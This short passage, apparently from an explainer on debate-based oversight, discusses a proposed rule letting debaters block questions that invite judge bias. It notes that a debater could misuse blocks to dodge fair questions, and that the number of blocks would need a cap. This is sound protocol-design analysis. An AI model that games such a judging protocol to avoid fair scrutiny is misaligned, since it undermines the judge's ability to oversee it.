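One proposed rule change would let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Bob could block "Is Alice's analysis up to professional standards?" and make Alice argue about the crash records instead. The debater who would suffer from the judge's deference has a good reason to use a block, but could also use it to avoid a fair question. The rules would therefore have to limit the number of blocks, just as the institute's proposal limits how many answers Bob can overwrite.
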